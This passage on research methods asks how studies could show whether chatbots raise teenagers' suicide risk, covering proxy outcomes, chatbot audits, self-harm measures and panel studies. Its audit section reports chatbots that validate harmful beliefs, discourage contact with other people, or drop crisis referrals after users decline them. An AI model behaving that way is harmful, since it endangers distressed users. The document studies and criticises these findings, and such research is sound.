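A study of average users would find almost no effect, even though emotional use led to 100 more attempts in the group at greatest risk. Chatbots could instead help the most desperate teenagers and harm some of the others. The UK government's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media* (2026) separates severe harm to individuals from the average impact on all young people, and treats both as important. The subgroup is not small. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 20.4% of American high school students had considered attempting suicide, though not necessarily in the past month.

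Researchers need to record suicidal thoughts before emotional use begins. If they ask afterwards, the chatbot may already have caused some of those thoughts, so they could be sorting teenagers by part of the effect they want to measure. They also need to choose the subgroup in advance, because testing 20 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one apparent effect by chance.

Teenagers who never start emotional use have no starting date from which researchers can follow them. Hernán and Robins solve this by treating each month as the start of a new trial. In January, researchers compare everyone who starts that month with everyone who is eligible but does not, and follow both groups for a year. In February they do the same with those who are still eligible. A girl who starts in March belongs to the comparison group in the January and February trials and to the exposed group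 in the March trial. To estimate the effect of continued use, researchers would stop counting her in the comparison groups once she starts, and adjust for the reasons that led her to start.

Nobody had tested either claim by August 2026, when Zuromski and colleagues reported that no study had followed young people over time to see how talking to chatbots affects their risk of suicide.

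## Choosing an outcome: from laboratory aggression to self-harm

Suicide attempts are uncommon, and researchers may not provoke them. Most chatbot studies therefore use *proxy outcomes*, which are easier to measure and stand in for the harm of interest. Examples include loneliness, mood and the wording of a chatbot's replies. Media researchers could not wait for participants to assault someone after watching a violent film, so they also used proxies, such as how many times a child hit a doll or how loud a noise a student would inflict on a stranger.

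### The inflatable doll

The best-known experiment, reported in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961), divided 72 children aged three to five at Stanford University's nursery school into three equal groups. One group watched an adult attack an inflatable doll, another watched an adult play quietly with construction toys, and the third saw no adult. In a deliberately odd attack, the adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it about the room, with remarks such as "Pow". The experimenter then frustrated every child by offering attractive toys and taking them away after about two minutes. Finally, each child spent 20 minutes in a room with a smaller doll, a mallet, dart guns and peaceful toys, while observers behind a one-way mirror recorded the child's behaviour in five-second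 intervals.

Boys who had watched a man attack an inflatable doll averaged 25.8 copied physical acts, against 2.0 for boys who had seen no adult. The boys who had watched the man averaged 11.9 punches, against 15.7 for those who had seen no adult. Only six boys had watched the man, but the results for all 72 children were similar. The adult's example had a strong effect on the copied acts but no significant effect on punching or on aggressive play with the guns. Children will punch an inflatable doll without encouragement, which is why Bandura and colleagues had the adult do unusual things to it. The experiment is good evidence that children imitate what they see, but a researcher who had chosen punching as the outcome would have reported no effect.

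In a later version, children watched the adult on film. The narration, in Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, defends the use of a doll by comparing it to testing bombardiers' skills on simulated targets rather than on San Francisco. This is a fair defence of the doll as a measure of learning, but a bombardier can do well on the test without wanting to bomb a city, and parents were worried about what their children would want to do.

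### The noise task

For adults, the usual measure is the competitive reaction time task. The original 1967 version used electric shocks, which later researchers replaced with noise. Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, describe a typical procedure. The experimenter tells a student that she will compete against another person to see who reacts faster. Before each trial, she sets the volume and duration of the noise that her opponent will hear if he loses, up to 100 decibels and five seconds. A yellow rectangle turns red after one to two seconds, and she clicks on it as fast as she can. If she loses, she hears a noise that he supposedly chose. In fact there is no opponent, and the computer follows a fixed programme in which she wins 11 of 25 trials, however fast she is.

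The table gives the first six trials of that programme, with volumes that two imaginary students might choose after playing different games.

| Trial | Fixed result | Noise the student hears | Volume set after a violent game | Volume set after a peaceful game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | None | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Lose | Volume 6, 3.5 seconds | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Win | None | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Lose | Volume 6, 2.5 seconds | 8 | 4 |
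| 5 | Lose | Volume 3, 3.5 seconds | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Lose | Volume 5, 1 second | 5 | 5 |

Both students average 5, so a researcher who compares average volumes would find no difference. One who counts settings of 8 or more would conclude that the violent game made its player more aggressive, but one who counts settings of 3 or less would conclude that it made her less aggressive. A researcher who uses only the first trial, before either student has heard a noise, would also find no difference.

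Something very similar happened with real data. In *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) found that published studies had calculated scores in at least 13 ways, and they applied these methods to three of their own experiments. Their measure of effect size, omega, is 0 when a game makes no difference. Its square is roughly the share of variation in scores that the game explains.

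| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect sizes | Statistically significant scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing game | 214 | Violent or stealthy route through the game | 0 to 0.10 | 0 of 13 |
| Shooting game | 84 | Grenades and gore or a toy gun with tennis balls | 0 to 0.39 | 2 of 13 |
| Football game | 76 | Losing or winning | 0.09 to 0.20 | 1 of 6 |

In the shooting game, the largest effect was on the number of high volume settings. Elson and colleagues also counted low settings, which was not one of the 13 scores, and found that the violent version increased those too (0.32). The two increases offset each other, so the effect on average volume was small and not significant (0.16). Researchers could therefore have used data from the same 84 people to report that violent games increase aggression, reduce it, or have no effect.

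Researchers had often switched between scores without explaining why. In a 2000 paper, for example, Craig Anderson and his co-author used four separate scores. Three showed no significant difference, but they still wrote of a "convergence of findings". In later papers with other colleagues, Anderson multiplied volume by a transformed measure of duration, or counted the settings from 8 to 10. Researchers can do all this without being dishonest, but trying several scores makes a false positive more likely. If a game has no effect and a researcher tries 13 independent scores at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will look significant is 49%. Real scores overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Elson later counted 157 scoring methods in 130 publications, according to Lobbestael and colleagues.

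A loud setting is also hard to interpret. In the role-playing experiment, the noise a participant had just received explained about a third of the variation in the noise he set next. He may have been retaliating, or trying to distract his opponent to win.

### The defence of the noise task

The scoring problem may be less serious than Elson's examples suggest. In *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms*, Hyatt and colleagues (2019) reanalysed four samples totalling 600 people and found that the links between personality and aggression varied only modestly with the scoring method. Traits such as psychopathy gave the most consistent results. But a stable personality trait may affect all 25 trials, while the after-effects of 12 minutes with a game are probably weaker and shorter, so the measured effect of a game may depend more on the scoring. In *A Morally Driven Case for Increasing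 Methodological Rigor in Aggression Science*, a later essay for the International Society for Research on Aggression, Hyatt writes that the choice of score "can meaningfully change conclusions". He puts the average laboratory study's chance of detecting a typical effect at 58%.

Lobbestael and colleagues tried to settle the matter with data from 423 people. They found that the settings participants chose before hearing the first unpleasant noise grouped together, as did the settings they chose afterward, which supports averaging unprovoked and provoked aggression separately. They also consider the task valid because scores rise when participants are provoked or have been drinking, and because scores correlate with self-reported aggression.

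Anderson and Bushman (1997), in *External Validity of "Trivial" Experiments*, make the best case for using such a task. Researchers cannot ethically induce people to attack each other, so an experiment on violence needs a stand-in. Anderson and Bushman expect general relations, for example that insults increase aggression, to carry over outside the laboratory, but not the noise settings themselves. They therefore compared results from inside and outside the laboratory. In both settings, men were more physically aggressive than women, and people with aggressive personalities were more physically aggressive than others. Violent media had an effect of 0.87 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.42 outside.

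This agreement deserves some weight, but the effect of violent media was twice as large in the laboratory as outside it, so a laboratory result is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Some of the aggression outside the laboratory was also very mild, such as honking a car horn, which was counted as a physical act in the comparison of men and women. Anderson and Bushman also concede that studies outside the laboratory are often weak evidence of causation, so a laboratory effect could match a real-world association caused by self-selection.

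Elson and colleagues repeat an example of how such comparisons can mislead. Hot weather makes people drink more outside the laboratory and rate others more harshly inside it, but those ratings don't measure drinking. In *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, McCarthy and Elson (2018) think the difficulty of measuring aggression in the laboratory may be unavoidable, because the mildest act that everyone would call aggressive is probably about the worst that an ethics committee would allow. Self-harm research faces a stricter limit, since it would be unacceptable to design an experiment to cause any self-harm.

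### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy is useful for judging an exposure if changing the proxy also changes the real outcome in the same direction; a correlation between the two isn't enough. According to *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, drug regulators ask for evidence that a biological link is plausible, that the proxy predicts the outcome, and that a treatment's effects on the proxy in trials correspond to its effects on the outcome.

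Blood pressure passes this test. As *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains, trials have shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood-pressure drug need only be shown to lower blood pressure. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes irregular heartbeats as a classic example of a proxy that failed, because drugs suppressed them but increased deaths in trials published in 1989 and 1992. Even in medicine, researchers often neglect to ask whether a proxy is valid. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 trials, of which 17% used a proxy as their main outcome. Only a third of the trials that used a proxy discussed its validity.

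The noise task has not passed this test. Its supporters can show that aggressive people choose louder noises, but Elson and colleagues knew of no data that would justify generalising from any version of the task to real acts of violence. For the task to pass, researchers would need to find an intervention that makes people choose quieter noises and show that it also reduces assaults.

### Loneliness, dependence and mood

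Chatbot studies commonly measure loneliness, emotional dependence and mood. All three are plausibly related to self-harm, and loneliness and low mood matter in their own right. But it is a mistake to treat a change in one of them as evidence about suicide.

A chatbot could reduce loneliness and still increase suicide attempts. Suppose that 1,000 distressed teenagers start using one. It makes 900 of them slightly less lonely, by 2 points on a questionnaire, and their attempts fall from 9 to 8 a year. The other 100 withdraw from their friends and stop telling anyone how they feel. Their loneliness rises by 3 points and their attempts rise from 10 to 15. A study that measured only loneliness would find a benefit, an average fall of 1.5 points, even though total attempts rose from 19 to 23.

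It is uncertain whether emotional dependence on a chatbot raises or lowers the risk of self-harm. One girl who is strongly attached to a chatbot may have given up her friends for it, while another may have had no friends and now has something that helps her get through the evening. Both girls could get the same score on a dependence scale. Researchers could call dependence a harm in itself, but they would need separate evidence that it leads to self-harm.

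Mood responds quickly, so researchers can measure it just before and after a conversation. But alcohol lifts many people's mood for an evening, and heavy drinking raises the risk of suicide. If a chatbot comforts a boy tonight by agreeing that his parents will never understand him, he may feel better at once but be less likely to get help over the following months.

### Audits of chatbots with simulated users

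Another common approach is the audit, in which researchers send a chatbot messages from an invented person in crisis and grade the replies. Audits need no human participants, so they are cheap and safe, and researchers can test every chatbot on the same situation.

In September 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations. Each began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line or a trusted person, the script declined, up to ten times. All 17 chatbots recommended help at the start, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They varied widely in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash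 through 9.94. In all five cases where two versions of the same chatbot were tested, the newer one stopped after fewer refusals.

It is unclear whether Gemini's persistence is better for users. Gemini rarely asked whether the user was safe, while the Claude models asked in almost every reply after a refusal. Gemini would therefore rank first on referrals but well behind the Claude models on questions about safety. The noise task had the same weakness, because its result depended on how it was scored. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. A user who hears about a crisis line for the tenth time might call it, or might close the app and talk to no one.

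In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play six invented characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations with chatbots. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then flagged bad behaviour by the chatbots, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging contact with other people. Companion apps (Character.AI and Replika) averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, against 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. The general-purpose chatbots varied widely, with Grok 4.3 averaging 12.0 flags and Claude Sonnet 5 averaging 1.4. A chatbot could recognise the danger and still respond badly. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% of all its conversations contained five or more flags.

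These differences are large, and a company whose product performs this badly has good reason to fix it. But Liao and colleagues describe the flags as "harm", although no people took part, so nobody could have been harmed. Fifteen flags against five does not mean three times the risk of suicide, because one reply can receive several flags and nobody knows how much danger each flag adds. The grading is also uncertain, because six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags but not how the grading model applied them to the conversations. That model also comes from the company that makes GPT-5.5, one of the two chatbots with the best results.

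Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. The script used by Nepal and colleagues declined help in the same words every time and had no age or history. The researchers also tested the chatbots through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and safeguards companies may add to their apps. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Chatbots Accommodate* that preset crisis prompts don't show how a chatbot treats someone who returns day after day. Over four weeks of repeated conversations, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

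Audits are more useful for measuring exposure than outcomes. They can show that one product discourages users from seeking help more often than another, and researchers can then compare self-harm among the two products' users. An audit score would become a valid proxy for self-harm if several such comparisons found less self-harm among users of the products with better scores.

### Measuring self-harm itself

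Researchers who want to avoid proxies can choose among several outcomes, which become rarer as they become more serious.

| Outcome | How common it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 20.4% of US high school students had considered an attempt (2023) | Answers depend on the question, and thoughts come and go |
| Self-injury without intent to die | Common in adolescence | People often hide it |
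| Suicide attempts | 4.4% of people in a British survey, at any time in their lives (2000) | Intent is hard to establish afterwards |
| Emergency visits for self-harm | Less common than self-harm, because many people seek no care | Visits depend on access to care and on who urges the person to go |
| Deaths by suicide | 8.9 per 100,000 people a year worldwide (2021) | Very rare, and officials record some as accidents |

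The British survey, which *Depression in patients with spondyloarthritis* cites, also found that nearly one in six people had at some time wished to be dead or considered suicide, but only about a quarter as many had attempted it. Suicidal thoughts are therefore themselves a proxy for attempts, and may be a poor one in studies of chatbots. If chatbots encourage people who already think of suicide to act, as the families allege, attempts could rise even if no more people had suicidal thoughts.

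Counts of emergency visits can also be misleading because a chatbot may affect whether injured users go to hospital. Persuading them to go would increase recorded visits while possibly saving lives, whereas encouraging secrecy would reduce recorded visits.

Deaths by suicide are the most certain outcome but the hardest to study. At the world rate, fewer than one a year would occur among 10,000 people. Even studies of suicide prevention seldom measure deaths. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* reviews nine studies that measured suicidal thoughts, three that measured attempts or related behaviour, and one that measured deaths and recorded none during 12 months of follow-up.

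The best-known instrument for measuring suicidal thoughts and attempts is the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale. It sorts suicidal thoughts into five levels, from a wish to be dead to a specific plan that the person intends to carry out. Separate questions about behaviour distinguish between actual attempts, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, preparations, and self-injury without any wish to die. A shorter option is the last question of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that many doctors use. But that question covers thoughts of being better off dead as well as thoughts of hurting oneself, so a positive answer could mean either. It doesn't cover attempts.

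An audit can use a standard scale without being a study of self-harm. Clinicians use the Columbia scale to find out what a real person has thought and done, but Nepal and colleagues adapted its levels into opening messages for a scripted user.

The wording of a question about self-harm can change the answer. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, a study of conversations in a hospital emergency department, found that patients disclosed self-harm in 8% of cases when the question invited a "no" and in 65% when it invited a "yes".

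Some of that gap may exist because staff phrased the question negatively when a patient already seemed safe. Even so, an interviewer who asks chatbot users "Have you hurt yourself?" and non-users "You haven't hurt yourself, have you?" could create a false difference between the two groups.

### Whether asking about suicide is dangerous

Some researchers avoid these questions for fear of putting the idea into someone's head. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* describes a 2015 survey in which 65% of ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

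The evidence on asking people about suicide is mostly reassuring. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, a meta-analysis of 13 articles, found no significant harm. Another meta-analysis, *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, found a small fall in suicidal thoughts (0.13 standard deviations) and 29% lower odds of suicidal behaviour after people took part in such research. The fall in thoughts was nearly twice as large among adolescents as among adults, though part of it may be natural recovery. The Mental Elf's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports that repeated questions did no detectable harm to children aged 8 to 12.

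This evidence has two gaps. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* describes a study that asked people about suicidal thoughts five times a day for a week without ill effect, but notes that nobody had tested such frequent questions in research on self-injury without intent to die. Smith (2023), in *Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?*, summarises a review in which suicide screening did not reduce attempts and may have increased them, though on very limited evidence. Screening programmes also include whatever care follows the questions, so the review is weak evidence against asking them.

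Leaving suicidal people out of a study is a more serious problem for chatbot research. Trials of psychological therapies often exclude them, according to The Mental Elf's account of a 2024 meta-analysis. A chatbot trial that did the same would leave out the people said to be especially susceptible, so a reassuring result would not show that chatbots are safe for them. Including them obliges researchers to step in when a participant is in danger. That help may prevent some attempts in both groups and make a harmful chatbot look safer than it is, but no ethical study can avoid this.

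### Fixing the outcome in advance

Anyone planning a chatbot study can avoid most of the trouble over the noise task by settling these points before collecting data:

1. Choose one primary outcome, as close to the harm in the claim as the study can reliably measure. If only a proxy is feasible, the conclusion should name it. A study of loneliness can conclude that a chatbot reduced loneliness, but not that it was safe.
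2. Write down the instrument, the exact questions, the period they cover and the calculation that turns answers into a score. "Suicidality on the Columbia scale" is too loose, because a researcher could later choose between the average level of suicidal thoughts, the worst level and the number of attempts.
3. Keep thoughts, attempts and deaths separate. In a combined count, suicidal thoughts would outnumber deaths by thousands to one, so the total would reveal almost nothing about deaths.
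4. Publish the plan with a date on it, or submit it as a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before the results are known. Any later change should appear in the paper with the reason for it.
5. Report every other outcome as secondary, including suicide attempts and deaths when there were none. SPRC's *Assessment of Suicidality in Depression Research*, a summary from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, recommends the same for depression trials.

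For the two claims about American teenagers, the primary outcome is a suicide attempt within 12 months. Every three months, interviewers who do not know which teenagers use chatbots would ask the Columbia scale's questions about attempts, using the same wording each time. The researchers would also search death records, because a study that relied on interviews alone would count deaths by suicide as missing data.

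## Surveys and panel studies: separating harm from self-selection

Most of the evidence on chatbot users comes from surveys, because researchers can question thousands of people in a few weeks without asking them to change their habits. The drawback is self-selection, and a simpler version of the earlier harmless-chatbot example shows how researchers try to correct for it. This version has 10,000 people and a chatbot that affects none of them. One in ten people is vulnerable and has a 20% risk of self-harm over the next year, while everyone else has a 2% risk. Of the vulnerable people, 30% become heavy users, compared with 10% of the others.

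| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 300 | 700 |
| Other people | 900 | 8,100 |
| Cases of self-harm | 60 + 18 = 78 | 140 + 162 = 302 |
| Risk of self-harm | 6.5% | 3.4% |

Heavy users have 1.9 times the risk of everyone else, entirely because a larger share of them are vulnerable. A researcher who knew which people were vulnerable could compare heavy users with everyone else separately among vulnerable people and among the rest. She would find a risk of 20% for both heavy users and others in the vulnerable group, and 2% for both in the other group, so the relative risk would fall to 1. Researchers who say they "adjusted for" or "controlled for" vulnerability have made a comparison of this kind.

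In practice, she would have to rely on a questionnaire. Say it correctly identifies 70% of the vulnerable people and mislabels 10% of the others as vulnerable. Adjusting for the questionnaire result would then lower the relative risk only to about 1.6. She could truthfully report that heavy users harmed themselves more often even after adjusting for measured vulnerability, although the chatbot had no effect on self-harm.

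### How strongly people at risk choose chatbots

The size of this false association depends on how strongly vulnerable people prefer chatbots. In RAND's survey, McBain and colleagues found that the odds of asking a chatbot for mental health advice were 1.89 times as high among young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and sex. The margin of error is wide, from 1.18 to 3.03. In the invented population, the corresponding figure is 3.9. Using RAND's figure instead would lower the harmless chatbot's relative risk from 1.9 to 1.3.

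Seeing a physician is a crude sign of vulnerability, though. Some teenagers in serious trouble don't see one, so the true preference could be stronger. The odds of asking a chatbot were also 2.10 times as high among females as among males, and 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14. Rates of self-harm also differ by age and sex, so any comparison of users with non-users has to adjust for both.

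Results from surveys that question people only once could mean that chatbot use causes distress or that distressed people turn to chatbots. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes a survey of 39,761 Ontario pupils, about 21% of whom had asked AI for help with their feelings or relationships. Those pupils were more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated, and the headline presents their chatbot use as a possible sign of distress. A survey of 1,131 adult users of Character.AI found that people with smaller social networks more often used the chatbots mainly for companionship, and that people who did so reported lower well-being. Stanford HAI's headline for that survey, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, instead presents chatbot use as a possible cause.

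Other surveys give conflicting results even on whether users are worse off. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that among 404 regular users of companion chatbots, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions had higher well-being, especially if they were very lonely. The results may differ because chatbots affect people differently in different countries, but they would also differ if different kinds of people chose to use them.

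### Two panels of television viewers

A panel study questions the same people at two or more times, so it can at least show what came first. The best-known panel on television began in 1960, when Leonard Eron and colleagues studied eight-year-olds in a rural part of New York State. The children named the classmates who started fights and pushed others around, and their mothers named the children's favourite programmes. The researchers found many of the children again ten years later. Among 211 boys, a preference for violent programmes at age 8 correlated with aggression at age 18 (r = 0.31), but aggression at 8 did not correlate with a preference for violent programmes at 18 (r = 0.01). If aggressive boys had simply preferred violent television, one would expect the second correlation to be substantial too.

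This was impressive but open to objection. At 18 the boys reported their own favourite programmes, which bore almost no relation to those their mothers had reported ten years earlier. If the later measure of viewing was poor, a correlation of 0.01 with it means little. The researchers also found no such pattern among girls. The Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee on Television and Social Behavior drew on this panel in its official American review, *Television and Growing Up* (1972), but saw only a "preliminary and tentative indication of a causal relation". It thought that any effect was probably limited to children already predisposed to aggression.

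Rowell Huesmann, who had worked with Eron, later followed another group of children, first studied at ages 6 to 10, into adulthood. *Longitudinal relations between children's exposure to TV violence* (2003) reports interviews with 329 of them about 15 years later. This time the pattern held for women as well as men, and it persisted after adjustment for childhood aggression, social class and intelligence, according to the University of Michigan's *Childhood viewing of TV violence affects women as well as men*. Huesmann suggested that feminism had made women freer to show aggression, and noted that television now had more aggressive heroines. Both explanations are possible, but researchers can usually find a reason why two studies differ after seeing the results.

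The television network NBC ran a larger panel with more frequent surveys, which *Television and Aggression* (Milavsky, Kessler and colleagues, 1996) summarises. Between 1970 and 1973, researchers surveyed about 2,400 primary-school children up to six times and 800 teenage boys up to five times, and also questioned samples of their parents and teachers. They tested whether children who watched more violence became more aggressive than their earlier aggression would predict. The associations were small and mostly not statistically significant. NBC had an obvious interest in that result, just as OpenAI has in the results of research on ChatGPT. Three years may also be too short to detect an effect that builds up through childhood, so the two panels do not directly contradict each other.

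### Why cross-lagged analysis can mislead

Eron's comparison of the two correlations across time was an early form of *cross-lagged analysis*. Researchers now usually fit two equations to the answers from successive surveys. With a chatbot, these would be:

- later distress = a × earlier distress + b × earlier use
- later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier distress

If b is positive, then among people who were equally distressed in one survey, the heavier users were more distressed in the next. Researchers tend to read this as a sign of harm. If d is positive, distressed people later used the chatbot more, which suggests self-selection. Both can be positive at once, as in Slater's proposed "downward spiral" for violent media.

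However, b can be positive even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Suppose a girl is usually lonely and spends most evenings with a chatbot. If the first survey follows a good weekend, she will report little loneliness but heavy use. By the next survey, she will probably be as lonely as usual. Her chatbot use will seem to have made her lonelier, although it only indicated how lonely she usually is.

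The false effect can be large. Suppose that distress and chatbot use don't affect each other, but both reflect a person's fixed level of unhappiness equally well, apart from random ups and downs. If the random part varies as much as the fixed part, any two measurements will correlate at 0.5, whether taken on the same day or a year apart. The equations then give 0.33 for both b and d, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that chatbots cause distress and distress causes chatbot use.

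With three or more surveys, researchers can separate stable differences between people from changes within each person. They estimate each person's usual levels of use and distress, then analyse only the departures from those levels. For example, they can test whether a girl who uses the chatbot more than usual is lonelier than usual at the next survey. This removes the influence of anything about her that stays the same, such as a difficult childhood, but not the influence of a breakup in March that led her both to use the chatbot more and to feel worse by summer.

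The timing of the surveys also matters. Surveys four months apart will probably miss the effect of a bad conversation if it fades within days, and a one-year panel will miss harm that takes two years to build up.

### What the panels on violent games found

By 2020, researchers had published more than two dozen panel studies of violent video games. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 of them and found an average association of 0.106 between playing violent games and later physical aggression, on a scale similar to a correlation. The association fell to 0.078 when they adjusted for other characteristics of the players. They concluded that playing violent games was meaningfully related to aggression over the long term.

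Researchers who think violent games cause aggression often point out, as *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* does, that playing them predicts later aggression even after adjustment for initial aggressiveness. That is a good answer to the simplest self-selection explanation, that boys who are already aggressive choose violent games. But a single measurement captures a boy's usual aggressiveness only roughly, so his taste in games may still reflect aggressiveness that the measurement missed.

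Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) interpreted the same research very differently. They combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found an average association of 0.059 between aggressive game play and youth aggression. They also gave each study one point for each of six good practices it followed, such as using a standardised measure of aggression, having the games' violence rated independently, or publishing an analysis plan in advance. The ten studies with at least three points had an average association of 0.012, which was not distinguishable from zero.

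The size of the association varied most with how a study measured aggression. Studies that used a standardised measure found an average association of 0.026, compared with 0.113 for the rest. This fits the history of the noise task, which can be scored in many ways. Adjusting for more of the participants' other characteristics made no clear difference. The association was also no larger over longer periods, although we would expect it to be if the effects of violent games accumulated.

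This analysis also warrants caution. Christopher Ferguson, one of its authors, had argued for years that the effects were negligible, and the only two studies in it with analysis plans published in advance were his own. The comparison of the ten best studies was also exploratory. Still, the difference between 0.026 and 0.113 is large enough to make treating the average of all the panels as the effect of violent games unwise.

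The two sides also disagreed about how small an effect can be and still matter. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance that 0.10 was the smallest correlation they would consider meaningful, though they acknowledged that others would choose a different threshold. Theirs would be too high for self-harm. In the invented population at the start of this section, a relative risk of 1.9 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.05, so a researcher using the 0.10 threshold would dismiss a real effect of that size.

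### Does loneliness lead to chatbots, or the reverse?

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports the most informative chatbot panel so far. The two psychologists surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys and 466 completed three. At any one survey, between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included regular social conversation and companionship as well as advice on life decisions.

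Whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. With a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, the influence seemed to run both ways. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

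In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that people's overall sense of connection is part of a stable self-image, which a technology is unlikely to change within months, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, but with two measures tested, the result for isolation could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The evidence for self-selection is stronger because it appeared with both measures.

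Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, which helps test one rival explanation. A breakup might make people lonely and also lead them to use a chatbot, creating a false association between the two. Participants did feel less connected after a breakup, but they did not use chatbots more, so breakups probably don't explain the results. Other changes, such as worsening depression, still could.

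A six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), offers less support for harm. People who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and had lower well-being at any one time, but the study did not find this pattern in changes over time. Its authors suggest the effects may be short-lived. Self-selection would also produce these results, because lonely people would use ChatGPT more without becoming lonelier.

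### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who also ran the Character.AI survey, conducted a panel study, *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 adult users in the United States and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. They measured well-being by averaging the answers to six questions on matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

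Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three kinds of use at the start directly predicted well-being a year later, after controlling for well-being at the start and chatbot use at the end. The standardised associations were only -0.03 or -0.04, and none was statistically significant. They then looked for an indirect path. Heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy use at that point was associated with lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations gave indirect associations of -0.02 to -0.03, which were statistically significant.

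The weak point is that the researchers measured later chatbot use and later well-being in the same survey. A man who became depressed in the eleventh month might use the chatbot more in the twelfth, and in the analysis his answers would count as evidence that sustained use had lowered his well-being. The second survey therefore has much the same problem as a one-time survey.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that chatbots reduce well-being by replacing time with other people. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the first survey didn't ask about time spent with others, so the data can't show whether heavier users had cut back on that time or had spent less of it from the start.

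To test how much the timing mattered, the researchers simulated each person's chatbot use between the two surveys by taking a weighted average of the two measurements. Chatbot use was associated with lower well-being at every weighting, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But the association weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start of the year, which would also be expected if low well-being led to chatbot use rather than the reverse.

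The study lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Comparing average life satisfaction among everyone at the start (4.99 out of 7) with the average among those who returned (4.41) would therefore exaggerate the decline.

Dropout can also hide harm. In a hypothetical study, 20 of 100 heavy users and 10 of 100 light users get worse. Half of the light users return for the follow-up, including 5 of the 10 who got worse, so 5 of the 50 who return (10%) are worse. Half of the heavy users who stayed well also return, but only 5 of the 20 who got worse do, so 5 of the 45 who return (11%) are worse. The rates among returning users are nearly equal, although heavy users were twice as likely to get worse.

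Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout by estimating each person's chance of returning and adding a term based on that estimate to their analysis. The estimates were fairly accurate, partly because people who had completed many tasks on Prolific were much more likely to return. But they acknowledge that the correction cannot account for reasons for dropping out that they did not measure. In a study of self-harm, one such reason would be that a participant was in hospital or had died.

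### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts rather than questionnaire answers. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika", and collected everything these users had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about general-purpose chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither.

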